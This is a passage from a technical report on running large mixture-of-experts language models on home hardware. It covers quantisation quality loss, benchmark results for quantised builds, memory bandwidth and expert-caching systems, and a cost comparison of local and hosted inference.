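Cutting the experts from MXFP4 to 2.25 bits saves about 68 GB. Cutting everything else from eight bits to 2.25 would save at most another 9 GB and would degrade the most sensitive parts. The table also shows that DeepSeek's own version was already mostly 4-bit. "Full precision" for V4-Flash means about 4.5 bits per weight, so the smallest build is a little over half the size of the original, whereas a 2-bit build of a 16-bit model would be about an eighth.

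Mixed precision seems to be essential at the lowest sizes. When Unsloth tested very small builds of DeepSeek-V3.1, standard 1-bit builds that treated all layers alike either failed to load or produced gibberish and endless repetition, while its own mixed-precision builds worked. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but independent research supports it. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding all experts to the same precision causes substantial losses below three bits.

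Precision can also vary between experts. One analysis found that the experts that handle rarer features need more bits, because they respond more weakly to their inputs and a rounding error of the same size is larger relative to the signal. On Mixtral and similar models, varying the precision this way reached averages below three bits without losing accuracy. GGUF files can't easily use this method, because they pack all of a layer's experts into a few large tables and give each table a single format.

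### Small errors change which experts run

The router is small enough to stay at 16 bits in nearly every build, but it can still send tokens to different experts in a quantised model because its inputs contain rounding errors from earlier layers.

In October 2026, Felicio measured how close routers' choices between experts are in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. Both use eight at a time. The median gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one rejected was between 0.047 and 0.078. At a gap of 0.05, the softmax formula would give the two experts weights only 5% apart, so a slight error can swap them. With the rest of the model at four bits, the routers selected a different set of experts in 40 to 57% of their decisions.

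The effect on the text was much smaller. Felicio reran the quantised models while forcing the routers to repeat the original model's choices, and found that routing accounted for only 7 to 15% of the changed tokens at four bits. The rest came from errors in the calculations themselves. A swap probably does little harm because it usually involves the lowest-ranked of the eight experts and replaces it with one that scored almost as high. At eight bits, routing accounted for 48 to 66% of the changes, though far fewer tokens changed and some of those cases may have been exact ties. Felicio didn't test MoE models above 30 billion parameters or models with quantised routers.

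### How much is lost at each level

Perplexity, the traditional measure of damage, shows how badly a model predicts a sample of real text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. It can miss changes, because some tokens become more likely and others less, and the two effects partly cancel. Many researchers therefore prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original's probabilities for the next token, p, with the quantised model's, q:

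divergence = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

The sum includes every possible next token, and the result is zero only if the two models agree exactly. A third measure counts flips, the cases where the most likely token changes (or, in some studies, where an answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right).

In *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) rounded the weights of all 6,144 experts in a Qwen MoE model and tested it on 88 requests. The table shows their results, converted to perplexity, beside Felicio's divergences for dense models under plain rounding, which uses none of the refinements above.

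| Bits | Qwen MoE: rise in perplexity | Dense models: divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | not tested | 0.0009 (median) |
| 4 | 5% | 0.108 (median) |
| 3 | 20% | 0.340 (median) |
| 2 | 157% | 8 to 18 |

Each bit removed reduces quality more than the one before. If the loss were proportional to the squared rounding error, it would quadruple with each bit removed. In Huang and colleagues' underlying figures, it grew 3.6-fold from four bits to three and 5.2-fold from three to two. Plain 2-bit rounding made Felicio's dense models unusable, changing 94 to 100% of their next-token choices, which explains why 2-bit builds rely on i-quants, importance matrices and mixed precision.

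The quality loss also varies by request, test and model size. At three bits, the average loss across the 88 requests was about a third higher than the median, because a minority of requests lost much more than the rest. Kurt found that a Q3_K_S build of the dense Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.6% to 68.3% on school mathematics problems but only from 72.5% to 71.9% on a test of common sense. A slightly larger 3-bit build, Q3_K_L, lost less than half as much on the mathematics problems. Small models probably lose the most quality. Lee found that they can lose a lot of accuracy at four bits, while models of around 70 billion parameters stay stable.

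Felicio found that flips grow roughly with the square root of divergence, so a build with a quarter of the divergence still changes about half as many tokens. The flip rate also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. In an experiment with pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, two copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but one lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained 5.

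### Long tasks expose more of the damage

A 3-bit build of the dense Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME, less than a point below the 16-bit original. But on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. An early mistake can spoil the rest of a DeepSWE task, which takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, according to Kim's comparison of the two results.

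The next table gives a selection of the results that Kim collected from Unsloth's tests of this model. Terminal-Bench consists of shorter command-line tasks.

| Build of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE, share of original's solved tasks | Terminal-Bench, share of original's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | 88% | 93% |
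| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3 2.20 bpw | 2.91 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |

Down to about 3.5 bits, these builds keep around nine tenths of the original's long-task ability. Below that the loss becomes steep, and the method matters as much as the size. At about 2.9 bits, Unsloth's build solved three times as many tasks as the EXL3 one. (Unsloth was testing its own product against competitors', but the gap is far too large for chance.)

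Better methods can lower the number of bits at which quality starts to fall steeply. Kim's method, NariQ, measures errors only on the tokens the model writes during agent sessions, not on the long files and tool outputs it reads. In Kim's tests, the original model solved 44 of 113 DeepSWE tasks. NariQ files solved 47 at 3.0 bits, 46 at 2.5 and 33 at 2.0, so the steep fall begins somewhere between 2.5 and 2.0 bits. These results come from one dense model with one attempt per task, and Kim's test setup differed from Unsloth's, so the two sets of percentages are only roughly comparable.

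Large MoE models seem to tolerate even smaller sizes. Unsloth reports that a nominally 1-bit build of the October revision of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 65.8% on DeepSWE. DeepSeek reports 74.2% for the original V4.1-Flash and 54.4% for the older V4-Flash. If the scores are comparable, the quantised build keeps 89% of the original's score and beats its unquantised predecessor. The true loss could be larger, since the October revision may be better than the version DeepSeek tested, and the test setups may differ.

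For the dense Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, Unsloth advises against using 1-bit builds as agents because they get stuck in loops, return empty replies and fail to call tools. Such a build agrees with the original model about 77% of the time when predicting the next token of a given text, but when it writes 32 tokens by itself, it reproduces the original's text in only about 8% of cases. Unsloth considers it usable for short factual questions, which suggests that quantisation degrades the ability to carry out a task sooner than it degrades knowledge.

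Even at four bits, a quantised model may score about as well as the original but work differently as an agent. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave AWQ and GPTQ copies of four coding models a set of competition problems and a tool for running their programs. None of the copies was significantly less accurate than its original. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, originally solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running its code and 25 after running it. Devstral tried to use the tool on 42% of problems before quantisation and on 27% or fewer afterwards. The study can't rule out a modest loss of accuracy, because the models solved few problems even before quantisation. The accuracy of the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell from 13.9% to about 11% with either method.

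### Why published scores overstate the home copy

Developers and testing firms usually run benchmarks on the full-precision model on a server. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* ranks models by these scores, although the models were chosen by whether a quantised copy would fit on the laptop. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model would score one to three points lower on its general index, and that the antirez build of V4-Flash would lose slightly more. V4-Flash leads the ranking with 47 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 46. This one-point lead is smaller than the estimated loss, so a laptop owner can't tell from the published scores which quantised copy is better.

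The overstatement varies with the model and the task. For gpt-oss it should be close to zero, since the released weights are already in MXFP4. For a 3-bit file it may be too small to notice on mathematics problems but large over a day of programming work. Home users also change conditions that the benchmark kept fixed. They may round the KV cache to save memory, and a slow machine may run out of time on tests like Terminal-Bench, which has a time limit for each task.

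Lee found that, for a given amount of memory, a larger quantised model generally beats a smaller 16-bit one, although quantised models often had trouble following instructions and detecting false statements.

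## Which home machines can run these models, and how fast?

The 87 GB build of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits on any machine with 128 GB of memory, but some of those machines can read it from memory more than four times as fast as others. The machines come in three designs. In a unified-memory machine, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. A gaming PC has a small amount of very fast memory on its graphics card and a larger amount of slower system memory. A workstation is built like a gaming PC but with professional graphics cards, several cards, or server processors with many memory channels.

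### Unified memory

Apple's chips have the most bandwidth of the unified-memory machines. In August 2026 Apple replaced the M3 Ultra with the M5 Ultra, which comes with up to 512 GB of memory and has 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 50% more than the M3 Ultra (Apple, 2026). The M5 Max, which Apple also sells in laptops, has up to 128 GB and 614 GB/s. Apple announced the newer M6 on the same day as the M5 Ultra, but put it in the Mac mini rather than its high-memory desktop.

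NVIDIA's DGX Spark and PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 also offer 128 GB of memory, but have less than half the M5 Max's bandwidth. Willison gives 273 GB/s for the Spark, and TokenFeed, a small news site, gives roughly 256 GB/s for the AMD chip. Tom's Hardware (2026) used these two for most of its local AI tests this year, and generally preferred the Spark for its all-round performance and wide software support.

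On memory this slow, an MoE model runs much faster than a dense model of similar size. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* reports 12.4 tokens per second for the dense Qwen3.6-27B, about a sixth of the 76 that Mori Shige measured on a Spark with the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Spark is better at serving several people at once than one. With eight simultaneous requests to the dense model, each reply slowed by only 12%, and total output was nearly seven times that of a single request.

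The Spark can do this because it has a lot of computing power for its bandwidth. Willison cites figures from EXO, which makes software for linking computers. They put the Spark at 100 trillion operations per second and the M3 Ultra at 26 trillion, although the M3 Ultra has three times the bandwidth. EXO therefore linked the two machines. The Spark read the prompt and sent the KV cache over a network cable to the Mac, which wrote the reply. The M5 Ultra may have made this arrangement unnecessary. Apple puts the new chip's peak AI computing power at up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's, which would bring it level with the Spark if the companies measure in the same way.

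Lawton (2026), in *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra*, reports 114 tokens per second for a 125-billion-parameter model on the M5 Ultra. A year earlier, a similar speed at home required a model small enough to fit in a graphics card's memory.

### Graphics cards

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card in these comparisons, reads its 32 GB of memory at 1.8 terabytes per second. The same PC's ordinary system memory runs at 80 to 90 GB/s, about a twentieth of that. A four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fits on the card and benefits from its full speed, while most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has to sit in the slower system memory. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026), who owns a 5090 PC, concedes that its bandwidth still gives it an edge, but he prefers the Mac because the PC is big, hot and noisy.

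The professional RTX PRO 6000 has about the same bandwidth and three times the memory, 96 GB. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compares it with an M5 Max laptop on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After a 4,000-token prompt, the card generated 98 tokens per second and the laptop 66. The card was only about 1.5 times as fast despite having three times the bandwidth, so it loses much more to overhead, as the M3 Ultra did with a very sparse model. The card had a larger advantage in reading prompts, and would take about 12 seconds to read 32,000 tokens, compared with about 30 for the laptop.

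Some models are too large for even one of these cards. GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, each have 753 billion parameters. A four-bit copy of GLM-5.2 takes up 433 GB, so holding it entirely on RTX PRO 6000 cards would require five of them. CraftRigs, a hardware blog, put the price at $8,500 per card in April 2026, so five would cost $42,500, not including the rest of the computer.

Adding a second graphics card also doesn't double the speed, because the cards have to exchange data over ordinary PCIe slots. When Wang and colleagues divided a model's experts between two RTX 5090s in the usual way, these exchanges took about 31% of the time spent on each layer. They halved the traffic by having each card add up its own experts' outputs before sending the result, and the two cards then processed prompts 1.64 times as fast as one.

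Most people who run large models therefore combine one or two graphics cards with plenty of main memory. *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for doing this on gaming PCs. The table lists its results alongside the other machines. Where the table gives two amounts of memory, the first is on the graphics cards. The prices for the AMD and NVIDIA mini PCs are April figures from CraftRigs (2026) and may well be out of date.

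| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model that fits | Measured tokens/s | Speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 PC | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $3,399 (April) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 2.4 bits | Probably close to the Spark | Bandwidth |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,699 (April) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 2.4 bits | 76 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), 12 (dense 27B) | Mori Shige, Classmethod |
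| Apple M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | Desktop from $2,499, before memory upgrades | DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 2.4 bits | 55–66 (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | Hardware Corner |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 256 or 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $10,799 or $22,299 | GLM-5.3 at four bits, with 512 GB | 114 (a 125B model) | Lawton |
| Gaming PC, RTX 5090 | 32 + 192 GB | 1,800 and 80–90 GB/s | Built from parts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as released | 22–25 (the same model) | Yang and colleagues |
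| Workstation, RTX PRO 6000 | 96 + 512 GB | 1,800 and 178 GB/s | About $8,500 for the card (April) | GLM-5.2 at four bits | 15 (the same model) | Yang and colleagues |
| Two server processors, two RTX 5090s | 64 + 1,152 GB | 1,800 and 1,228 GB/s | Built from parts | Kimi K2 at eight bits | 21.5 (DeepSeek-R1 at eight bits) | Wang and colleagues |

### The memory shortage of 2026

A machine with the same amount of memory cost far less a year earlier. Memory costs rose about 350% in a year, to four and a half times the old price, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The usual explanation is demand from AI data centres. In July, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called the increase "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing".

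Apple stopped selling its high-memory desktops for several months. In March 2025 a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra and 512 GB of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. By May it had withdrawn the 256 GB option too, leaving only 96 GB. In late June it raised the price of the 96 GB model by $1,300, to $5,299.

Apple brought back the large memory options with the M5 Ultra, but at a higher price per gigabyte. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) reported on 28 October that the 512 GB machine would cost $22,299 and reach buyers from late November. Going from 96 to 512 GB costs $37 per gigabyte, up from less than $10 on the M3 Ultra. TechRadar calculates that this rise is roughly in line with the market. However, Apple charges much more per gigabyte for the second 256 GB than for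 the first, so two 256 GB machines cost $701 less than one 512 GB machine (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*).

A buyer also has to choose the amount of memory when ordering. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* finds the machine faster than a DGX Spark and a Threadripper workstation, but criticises the price of its memory and the fact that more can't be added later.

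PCs can take more memory later, but the shortage affects them too. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 per gigabyte. If IDC's increase applied to that price in full, the 1,152 GB in their machine would cost about $15,500 instead of $3,500, and the 192 GB in the gaming PC about $2,600 instead of $600. These figures are rough because the $3 price may already include part of the rise, but higher memory prices do reduce the savings from keeping experts in main memory.

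### What happens when a model doesn't fit

When a model is too big for the graphics card, the program puts the routed experts in main memory. It keeps the attention layers, the router and any shared experts on the card because every token uses them.

The main processor can then run a chosen expert directly from main memory. The graphics card sends it the token's numbers, which take up a few kilobytes, and gets the result back. Copying the expert to the card would mean moving its weights, which take up about 13 MB per expert in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sending the token's numbers is therefore much faster, as long as main memory can supply the weights to the processor quickly.

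Wang and colleagues, who presented their system at the OSDI conference in July 2026, solve that problem with server hardware. Their two AMD processors have 24 memory channels in total, compared with two in a normal PC, and a combined bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s, about the same as an M5 Ultra. They could therefore run DeepSeek-R1 at its original eight bits per weight.

For each layer, the graphics card spends about 350 microseconds on attention, and then the processors spend about 450 on the experts. Over 61 layers that adds up to roughly 50 milliseconds per token, which agrees with the measured speed of 21.5 tokens per second. Rounding the model to four bits raised the speed to 28 tokens per second, a gain of only 30%, presumably because rounding the experts doesn't shorten the time spent on attention. With one conversation running, the processors are idle while the card works, and the card is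 idle while they work. With two, the card can work on one conversation while the processors work on the other, which raised total output by 50%.

Reading a prompt needs the opposite arrangement. A prompt of several thousand tokens uses almost every expert in every layer, and the arithmetic overwhelms the main processors. KTransformers, which leaves this work to them, would need an estimated 100 seconds for a 32,000-token prompt. Wang and colleagues copy the weights to the card after all:

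1. One process loads the next experts from main memory into a buffer on the card.
2. Meanwhile the card runs the prompt's tokens through the experts it already has.
3. Another process frees the space of experts that have finished.

The system copies each expert to the graphics card only once for thousands of tokens, so copying adds little time per token. With one RTX 5090, it processes up to 1,200 prompt tokens per second and finishes the 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds, a target taken from cloud services. With two cards, it processes more than 1,800 per second. For prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, copying takes more time than it saves, so the CPUs handle those.

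The paper calls its processors low-end, which is true among server processors, but a machine with 24 memory modules is a server even if someone keeps it at home.

### Keeping popular experts on the card

A PC with two memory channels can't read a large model's weights from main memory fast enough to run it at a comfortable speed. Yang and colleagues' system, FreeToken, works around this by using all the spare memory on the graphics card to cache experts. When it needs room for another expert, it discards the one that has gone unused for longest.

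This works because models tend to reuse experts within a short stretch of text. Yang and colleagues recorded which experts the models used during real tasks, then replayed the record under three ways of filling the card with experts. The table shows how often the needed expert was missing from the card.

| How the program fills the card | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (11% of experts fit) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 16 bits (37% fit) |
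|---|---|---|
| Fixed when the model loads (llama.cpp) | 89% | 62% |
| Chosen while reading the prompt (KTransformers) | 59% | 41% |
| Updated as the model writes (FreeToken) | 39% | 16% |

The fixed arrangement keeps 11% of the experts on the card, and the one needed is there 11% of the time, which is no better than chance. FreeToken raises this to 61% with the same amount of memory. That is higher than the repeats in Mixtral would suggest, partly because the cache holds experts used for many recent tokens, not just the last one.

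For the missing experts, FreeToken divides the work. It copies some to the card, where they may be useful again, and has the main processor run the rest in place. Both jobs draw on the same main memory, so the processor gets only the bandwidth that copying leaves over. With m experts missing, the two jobs finish at the same moment if the number copied is

q = m × (bandwidth of the link to the card) ÷ (bandwidth of main memory)

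On a laptop with an RTX 4060, the link to the GPU carries 11.8 GB/s and main memory delivers 47.5 GB/s, so FreeToken copies a quarter of the experts missing from GPU memory. On a desktop with an RTX 5090, the link carries 49 GB/s and main memory delivers 53.8 GB/s, so it copies nine tenths. This doesn't degrade the model's output, because every expert the router chose still runs.

FreeToken ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 22 to 25 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, using the precision DeepSeek released. This was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the best rival program. The test ran on a rented server limited to a few processor threads to imitate a home PC. That setup could have overstated the speed, but FreeToken was only 4% slower on a real desktop with two memory channels.

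Loading experts that are missing from the cache no longer explains most of the delay. When 39% of the required experts are missing, each token needs about 1.3 GB from main memory. That transfer takes around 17 milliseconds, while the measured time per token was 40 to 45 milliseconds, so better caching alone would improve speed only to a limited extent.

The laptop result may matter to more people. The laptop had 8 GB of graphics memory and 32 GB of main memory, and it ran a four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 39 tokens per second.

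A machine that generates text quickly can still be unusable if it takes too long to start replying. AI agents add tool results and delete old text at almost every step, so the computer often has to reprocess thousands of tokens. In the tests on the RTX 5090, the longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds with FreeToken, 232 seconds with llama.cpp and 946 seconds with KTransformers. OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, times out after 120 seconds by default.

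### Streaming experts from disk

If main memory is also too small, the experts can stay on the disk. A fast drive reads about 7 GB/s, less than a tenth of the speed of a PC's main memory, so the model can read very little data per token.

In March 2026 a programmer, Dan Woods, ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory at about 5.5 tokens per second. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Woods gave the AI agent Claude Code a 2023 Apple paper on running models from flash storage, and had it carry out 90 experiments and write the program. The program kept the parts of the model used for every token, 5.5 GB, in memory and read the experts, rounded to two bits, from a 120 GB file on disk.

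Woods's version also ran only four experts in each layer, fewer than Alibaba designed the model to use. *PagedMoE* (2026), a later study of the same problem, confirms that the model normally runs 10 of its 512 experts per layer. At the size of Woods's file, four experts per layer come to about 0.9 GB per token and 10 to about 2.2 GB. With all 10, the laptop would probably have generated two or three tokens per second.

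The headline speed therefore comes from a reduced version of the model. Claude judged its two-bit output indistinguishable from four-bit output, but Willison found that the description of those tests lacked detail. Woods then found that the two-bit version could no longer call tools properly, which fits the pattern of quantisation damaging agents' work before it damages short answers. He switched to four-bit experts, which increased the file size to 209 GB, and the model ran at 4.36 tokens per second. Using ten four-bit experts per layer at that speed would have meant fetching about 17 GB every second, so that version probably still used fewer than ten.

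Willison (2026) reports that others soon ran the same Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a 128 GB MacBook at about 1.7 tokens per second.

Two research systems from November 2026 deal with limited disk bandwidth in different ways. *PagedMoE* keeps every expert available on disk, caches some in main memory and varies their precision from token to token. *KEEP*, which extends FreeToken to disks, records which experts the model uses while reading the prompt, then generates the reply using only the experts it has kept. This removes the need to predict which experts a conversation will use. It also changes what the model computes, as Woods's version did and FreeToken doesn't.

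### Linking several machines

People who run the largest models at home mostly link Macs together. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes four M3 Ultra machines with 1.5 TB of memory between them, worth about $39,600 before the shortage raised prices. They ran Kimi K2 at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection, and at 25 tokens per second when each Mac could read the others' memory directly over Thunderbolt.

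Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model, Muse Spark Open, with such clusters in mind. Bell (2026), in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*, reported that it needs 1 TB of memory. Its four-bit files take 493 GB, which leaves too little room on a 512 GB Mac for the KV cache and the rest of the system. Meta's guide specifies two 512 GB machines or four with 256 GB. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports more than 36 tokens per second on four machines. At current prices, four 256 GB machines cost about $43,200.

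### What is still out of reach

No ordinary home computer can run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 at a useful speed and quality. A typical gaming PC, or a laptop with 16 to 64 GB of memory, would have to stream either model from disk. In the nearest measured case, Kimi K2.5 takes about five minutes to write a 500-token answer on a far better equipped laptop. At that speed, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens during a task would take more than three hours, not counting the time to read its prompts.

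More rounding doesn't make GLM-5.3 practical on a 128 GB machine, because the model would have to average about 1.2 bits per weight to leave some space for the KV cache. A recipe like the one antirez used for V4-Flash, at 2.44 bits, would shrink it to about 230 GB. That might just fit on the $10,799 Mac, but such rounding makes the model worse at long tasks.

A private buyer with a lot of money could run GLM-5.3 at four bits. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation ran its predecessor, which is the same size, at 15 tokens per second, twice the speed of llama.cpp on the same hardware. A 512 GB M5 Ultra would reach an estimated 26 tokens per second, using the rule of thumb that actual speed is about half the maximum that memory bandwidth allows.

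At four bits, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB and would fill three 512 GB Macs, which cost almost $67,000. Even at 2.44 bits it would need more than 850 GB. It also uses three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, so it would run much more slowly on the same cluster. A 128 GB laptop streaming it from disk would probably generate about one token every two seconds.

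## What does local running cost, and how capable a model does it buy?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model for free, so a home user pays only for the computer and its electricity. Hosted services charge by the token. To compare the two, the user has to spread the price of the machine over all the tokens it will ever write:

cost per token = price of the machine ÷ tokens written in its lifetime + electricity per token

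### A worked example

Suppose a machine costs $5,000, lasts three years, generates 30 tokens per second and runs 20% of the time, or almost five hours a day. These figures would roughly fit a computer with 128 GB of memory running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over three years the machine would generate about 568 million tokens, so the hardware costs $8.80 per million. Generating a million tokens takes 9.3 hours, which adds $0.21 of electricity at 150 watts and $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $9 per million tokens.

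The table shows how much the result depends on use. The last row uses the DGX Spark's April price of $4,699 and the 76 tokens per second that Mori Shige measured with a smaller model. It assumes the same 150 watts.

| Machine and use | Tokens in three years | Hardware per million | Electricity per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 machine, one hour a day | 118 million | $42.30 | $0.21 |
| $5,000 machine, 20% of the time | 568 million | $8.80 | $0.21 |
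| $5,000 machine, never idle | 2.8 billion | $1.76 | $0.21 |
| DGX Spark with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 20% of the time | 1.4 billion | $3.27 | $0.08 |

These figures count the full price of the computer as a cost of running the model. An owner who also uses the computer for other work, or sells it for half its price after three years, pays much less per token.

### What hosts charge for the same model

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. On 4 December 2026 it listed the July version of V4-Flash at $0.27 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). That is about a thirty-third of the cost in the example. The hosted copy is also better, because a 128 GB machine can only hold the model at a lower precision than DeepSeek's release.

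At that price, a host would charge $153 for all the text the $5,000 machine generates in three years. Generating it at home would use $118 of electricity, so the buyer would recover $35 of the machine's price.

For someone who already owns the computer, electricity is the only cost that counts, and running a model locally costs about the same as using a hosted one, depending on the hardware. A gaming PC that drew 500 watts at the same speed would use about $0.70 of electricity per million tokens, more than twice the hosted price. Small models on efficient machines cost less to run. The laptop that ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 39 tokens per second would use about $0.11 of electricity per million tokens if it drew 100 watts. For comparison, OpenRouter's price for gpt-oss-20b, another small MoE model, rose from $0.085 on 21 November to $0.30 on 30 November, according to overfeed.news' *openai/gpt-oss-20b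 price rises on OpenRouter* (2026).

Processing prompts also costs money, and AI agents read far more than they write. If the $5,000 machine processes 1,000 prompt tokens per second, which is optimistic for a model of this size, a million input tokens cost about $0.27. OpenRouter's listed price was $0.045. Hosting is still cheaper, but by a factor of six instead of 33. An agent that reads a million new tokens and writes 20,000 would cost about $0.45 at home and $0.05 hosted.

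Agents often resend the same long text at every step, and hosts give large discounts for text whose KV cache they have kept. For the newer V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached input tokens outside peak hours, a fiftieth of the normal $0.15, according to a VentureBeat article on the model's launch (Franzen, 2026). A home computer can also keep its cache, which makes rereading unchanged text nearly free.

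Hosted prices vary a lot. The July version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens at release, according to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Over the following months, the input price listed on OpenRouter ranged from $0.0051 on 3 October to $0.44 on 20 October. The site overfeed.news recorded 45 price changes in 91 days and attributes the latest ones to DeepSeek. But the listed prices often jump to a new pair of values and return within a day or two, so the listing is probably switching between hosts with different prices.

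On 10 October, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex, listed 29 hosts that users can switch between. A low headline price can be misleading. One host charged $0.005 per million input tokens but $1.28 for output. Some hosts label their copy four-bit, which for this model probably just means the format DeepSeek released.

### Why servers are cheaper

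Idle time explains part of the difference. A host with customers around the world can keep its machines busy for most of the day, whereas the machine in the example is idle for 80% of it. Even if that machine ran all day, its tokens would cost about $2 per million, seven times the hosted price.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from batching, or processing many conversations at once. With 100 conversations in progress, a server running a dense model can read each weight once and use it for 100 tokens, while a home computer uses it for one. Memory bandwidth limits decoding speed, so the server generates many more tokens per second.

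An MoE model makes this harder, because different conversations need different experts. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight at random for each token. One token then has a 31 in 32 chance of not using a particular expert. The chance that 32 tokens all leave it unused is (31/32)³², or about 36%, so the other 64% of experts, about 163, have to be read. In general, with N experts, k chosen per token and B tokens in the batch:

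experts read = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ)

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read per layer | Expert reads per token | Saving, MoE experts | Saving, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | none | none |
| 8 | 57 | 7.2 | 1.1-fold | 8-fold |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 | 1.6-fold | 32-fold |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 | 4-fold | 128-fold |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |

Processing eight tokens in a batch saves almost no reading, because the tokens rarely share an expert. By 128 tokens, the server reads nearly every expert at each step, so further tokens add almost no reading and the saving grows in proportion to the batch size. An MoE model of this shape needs 32 times as many simultaneous conversations as a dense model to use each expert weight it reads as often.

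Batching saves somewhat more than the table shows. Routers favour some experts over others, so a batch uses fewer distinct experts than it would if they were chosen at random. Every token also uses the attention weights and any shared experts, which a server can read once for the whole batch, as it would with a dense model.

A popular hosted model gets enough traffic to run very large batches. If a server reads all of V4-Flash's released files, about 162 GB, once to generate 1,024 tokens, it reads about 0.16 GB per token. A single user's machine has to read the 13 billion active parameters for every token, which is at least 6.5 GB at four bits each. The server therefore reads about a fortieth as much per token. It can also divide the experts among many graphics cards, so that each card holds and reads only a few of them.

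Batching has limits. Each conversation has its own KV cache, which the server has to store and read separately, so long conversations use up memory and bandwidth however many customers there are. Once a batch is large enough that arithmetic becomes the slow part, making it bigger saves nothing.

Hosts' discounts fit this explanation. Doubleword, a company that specialises in batch work, charges $0.18 per million output tokens from V4-Flash for an immediate answer and $0.09 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. Waiting lets the host collect bigger batches and run them on machines that would otherwise be idle. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists a similar discount at one host for a "flex" service with an uptime of only 81%. DeepSeek doubles its prices at busy times. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), the peak hours are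 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, so a customer in New York pays the lower rate for the whole working day.

Home users can batch requests too, if they have enough work to do in parallel. A DGX Spark running the dense Qwen3.6-27B produces nearly seven times as much output when it answers eight requests at once as when it answers one. If it did so day and night for three years, its output would cost about $0.65 per million tokens, including electricity. That is much closer to hosted prices, but few people have eight long jobs running at all times. Someone who chats with a model in the evening pays several dollars per million tokens or more.

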